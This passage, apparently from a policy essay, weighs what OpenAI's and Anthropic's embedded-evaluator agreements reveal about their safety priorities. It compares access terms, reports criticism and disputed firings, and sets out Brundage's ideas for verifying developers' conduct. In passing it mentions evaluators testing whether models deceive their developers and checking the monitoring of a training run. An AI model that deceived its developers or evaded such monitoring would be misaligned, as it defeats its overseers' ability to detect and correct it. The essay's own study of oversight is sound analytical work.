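OpenAI's quick match reveals little about its preferences, because we would expect the same from a developer that shared Anthropic's concerns and from one that didn't. A concerned developer might have wanted outside evaluators all along but feared that a rival without them would move faster, and Anthropic's commitment reduced that fear. An unconcerned developer would also have matched the pledge, since the announcement itself took almost no effort and people would have asked what OpenAI had to hide if it had stayed silent.

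Letting the evaluators in is riskier for a developer than promising to, because they may find something embarrassing. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR after 33 days, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations after 65. The table compares METR's terms with those of Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

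| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
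| Publication | Needs no prior approval | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about removals | What kind of material it was and whether they agree | How the removal affects their conclusions |

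OpenAI's other agreements are also limited in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to assess its monitoring. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

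Critics argue that the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments as a voluntary step with credible partners, but notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

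In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and the dispute over why added to the doubts. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports the company's explanation that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If other employees believe this too, they may tell evaluators less, whatever the written terms allow.

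Anthropic's terms are more generous, but factors other than a preference for safety could explain this. METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year, so closer access was a smaller step. Anthropic had also proposed the idea and would have looked foolish if it had failed to carry it out. OpenAI might have had sound security reasons for limiting access after its summer. If an averse developer would grant broad access half the time and an unconcerned one a quarter of the time, narrow access would lower the estimate of aversion only from 33% to 25%.

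Anthropic's choice of evaluators has drawn criticism too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic would also pay Accenture for the work. Tom's Guide cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and computing credits. Evaluators in a tier below METR's, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

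The assessments at OpenAI end after weeks or months unless the company renews them, and no law requires either developer to keep evaluators. But this kind of restraint is harder to reverse quietly than a training pause. METR could tell the public at once if Anthropic withdrew its access, while nobody outside OpenAI announced that training had restarted.

### Evidence that would narrow the question

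None of these cases can identify a developer's type. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed a different goal before the 2024 American election. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, asked how a developer could show that it is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that:

- the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let them steal the means to do so;
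- its statements about risks and precautions are complete and accurate;
- its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate;
- it does not plan to cause harm, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to respond.

Most of this concerns conduct, which outsiders can inspect, and only the last point concerns intentions. A rival deciding whether to slow down may need to know only about conduct. Brundage argues that developers cut corners partly because they expect others to, and that being careful is easier when you know others are careful too.

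Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and weaken security. Brundage points out that arms control faced the same problem, and that inspectors now visit chemical factories without taking their commercial secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. Brundage suggests running similar trials for AI companies, tracking large computing facilities, and rewarding people anywhere who report false claims, such as when a company shows auditors a different model from the one that matters. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows why protecting employees who report would be as important as rewarding them.

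Brundage thought that no pre-release testing had come close to his standard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives one reason. Evaluators used to see mainly the finished model, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so their tests could not have caught it. Evaluators inside a company can watch the earlier stages and would know if a paused run had restarted.

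Evaluators working inside a company could also find evidence about its motives and, if their terms allow, publish it. The most useful evidence would be records of how the company reached a decision. Minutes from 20 September could show whether OpenAI's managers discussed harm to outsiders or mainly lawsuits, and how much they expected the pause to cost. Such records are most convincing when the people writing them didn't expect anyone else to read them, which will be less common once evaluators work in the building.

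Comparing companies would also help. If every developer that suffered a public break-in paused for about two weeks, one company's pause would reveal little about that company. If half of them carried on, the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 used above would be too high, and a pause could be much better evidence. So far there have been too few comparable incidents to estimate either probability.

An observer could learn more from restraint that continues after the lawsuits and inquiries have ended, particularly if a rival is about to profit from it. Even this evidence may go out of date. In early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and new owners may have different aims from the people who withheld Mythos Preview in April.
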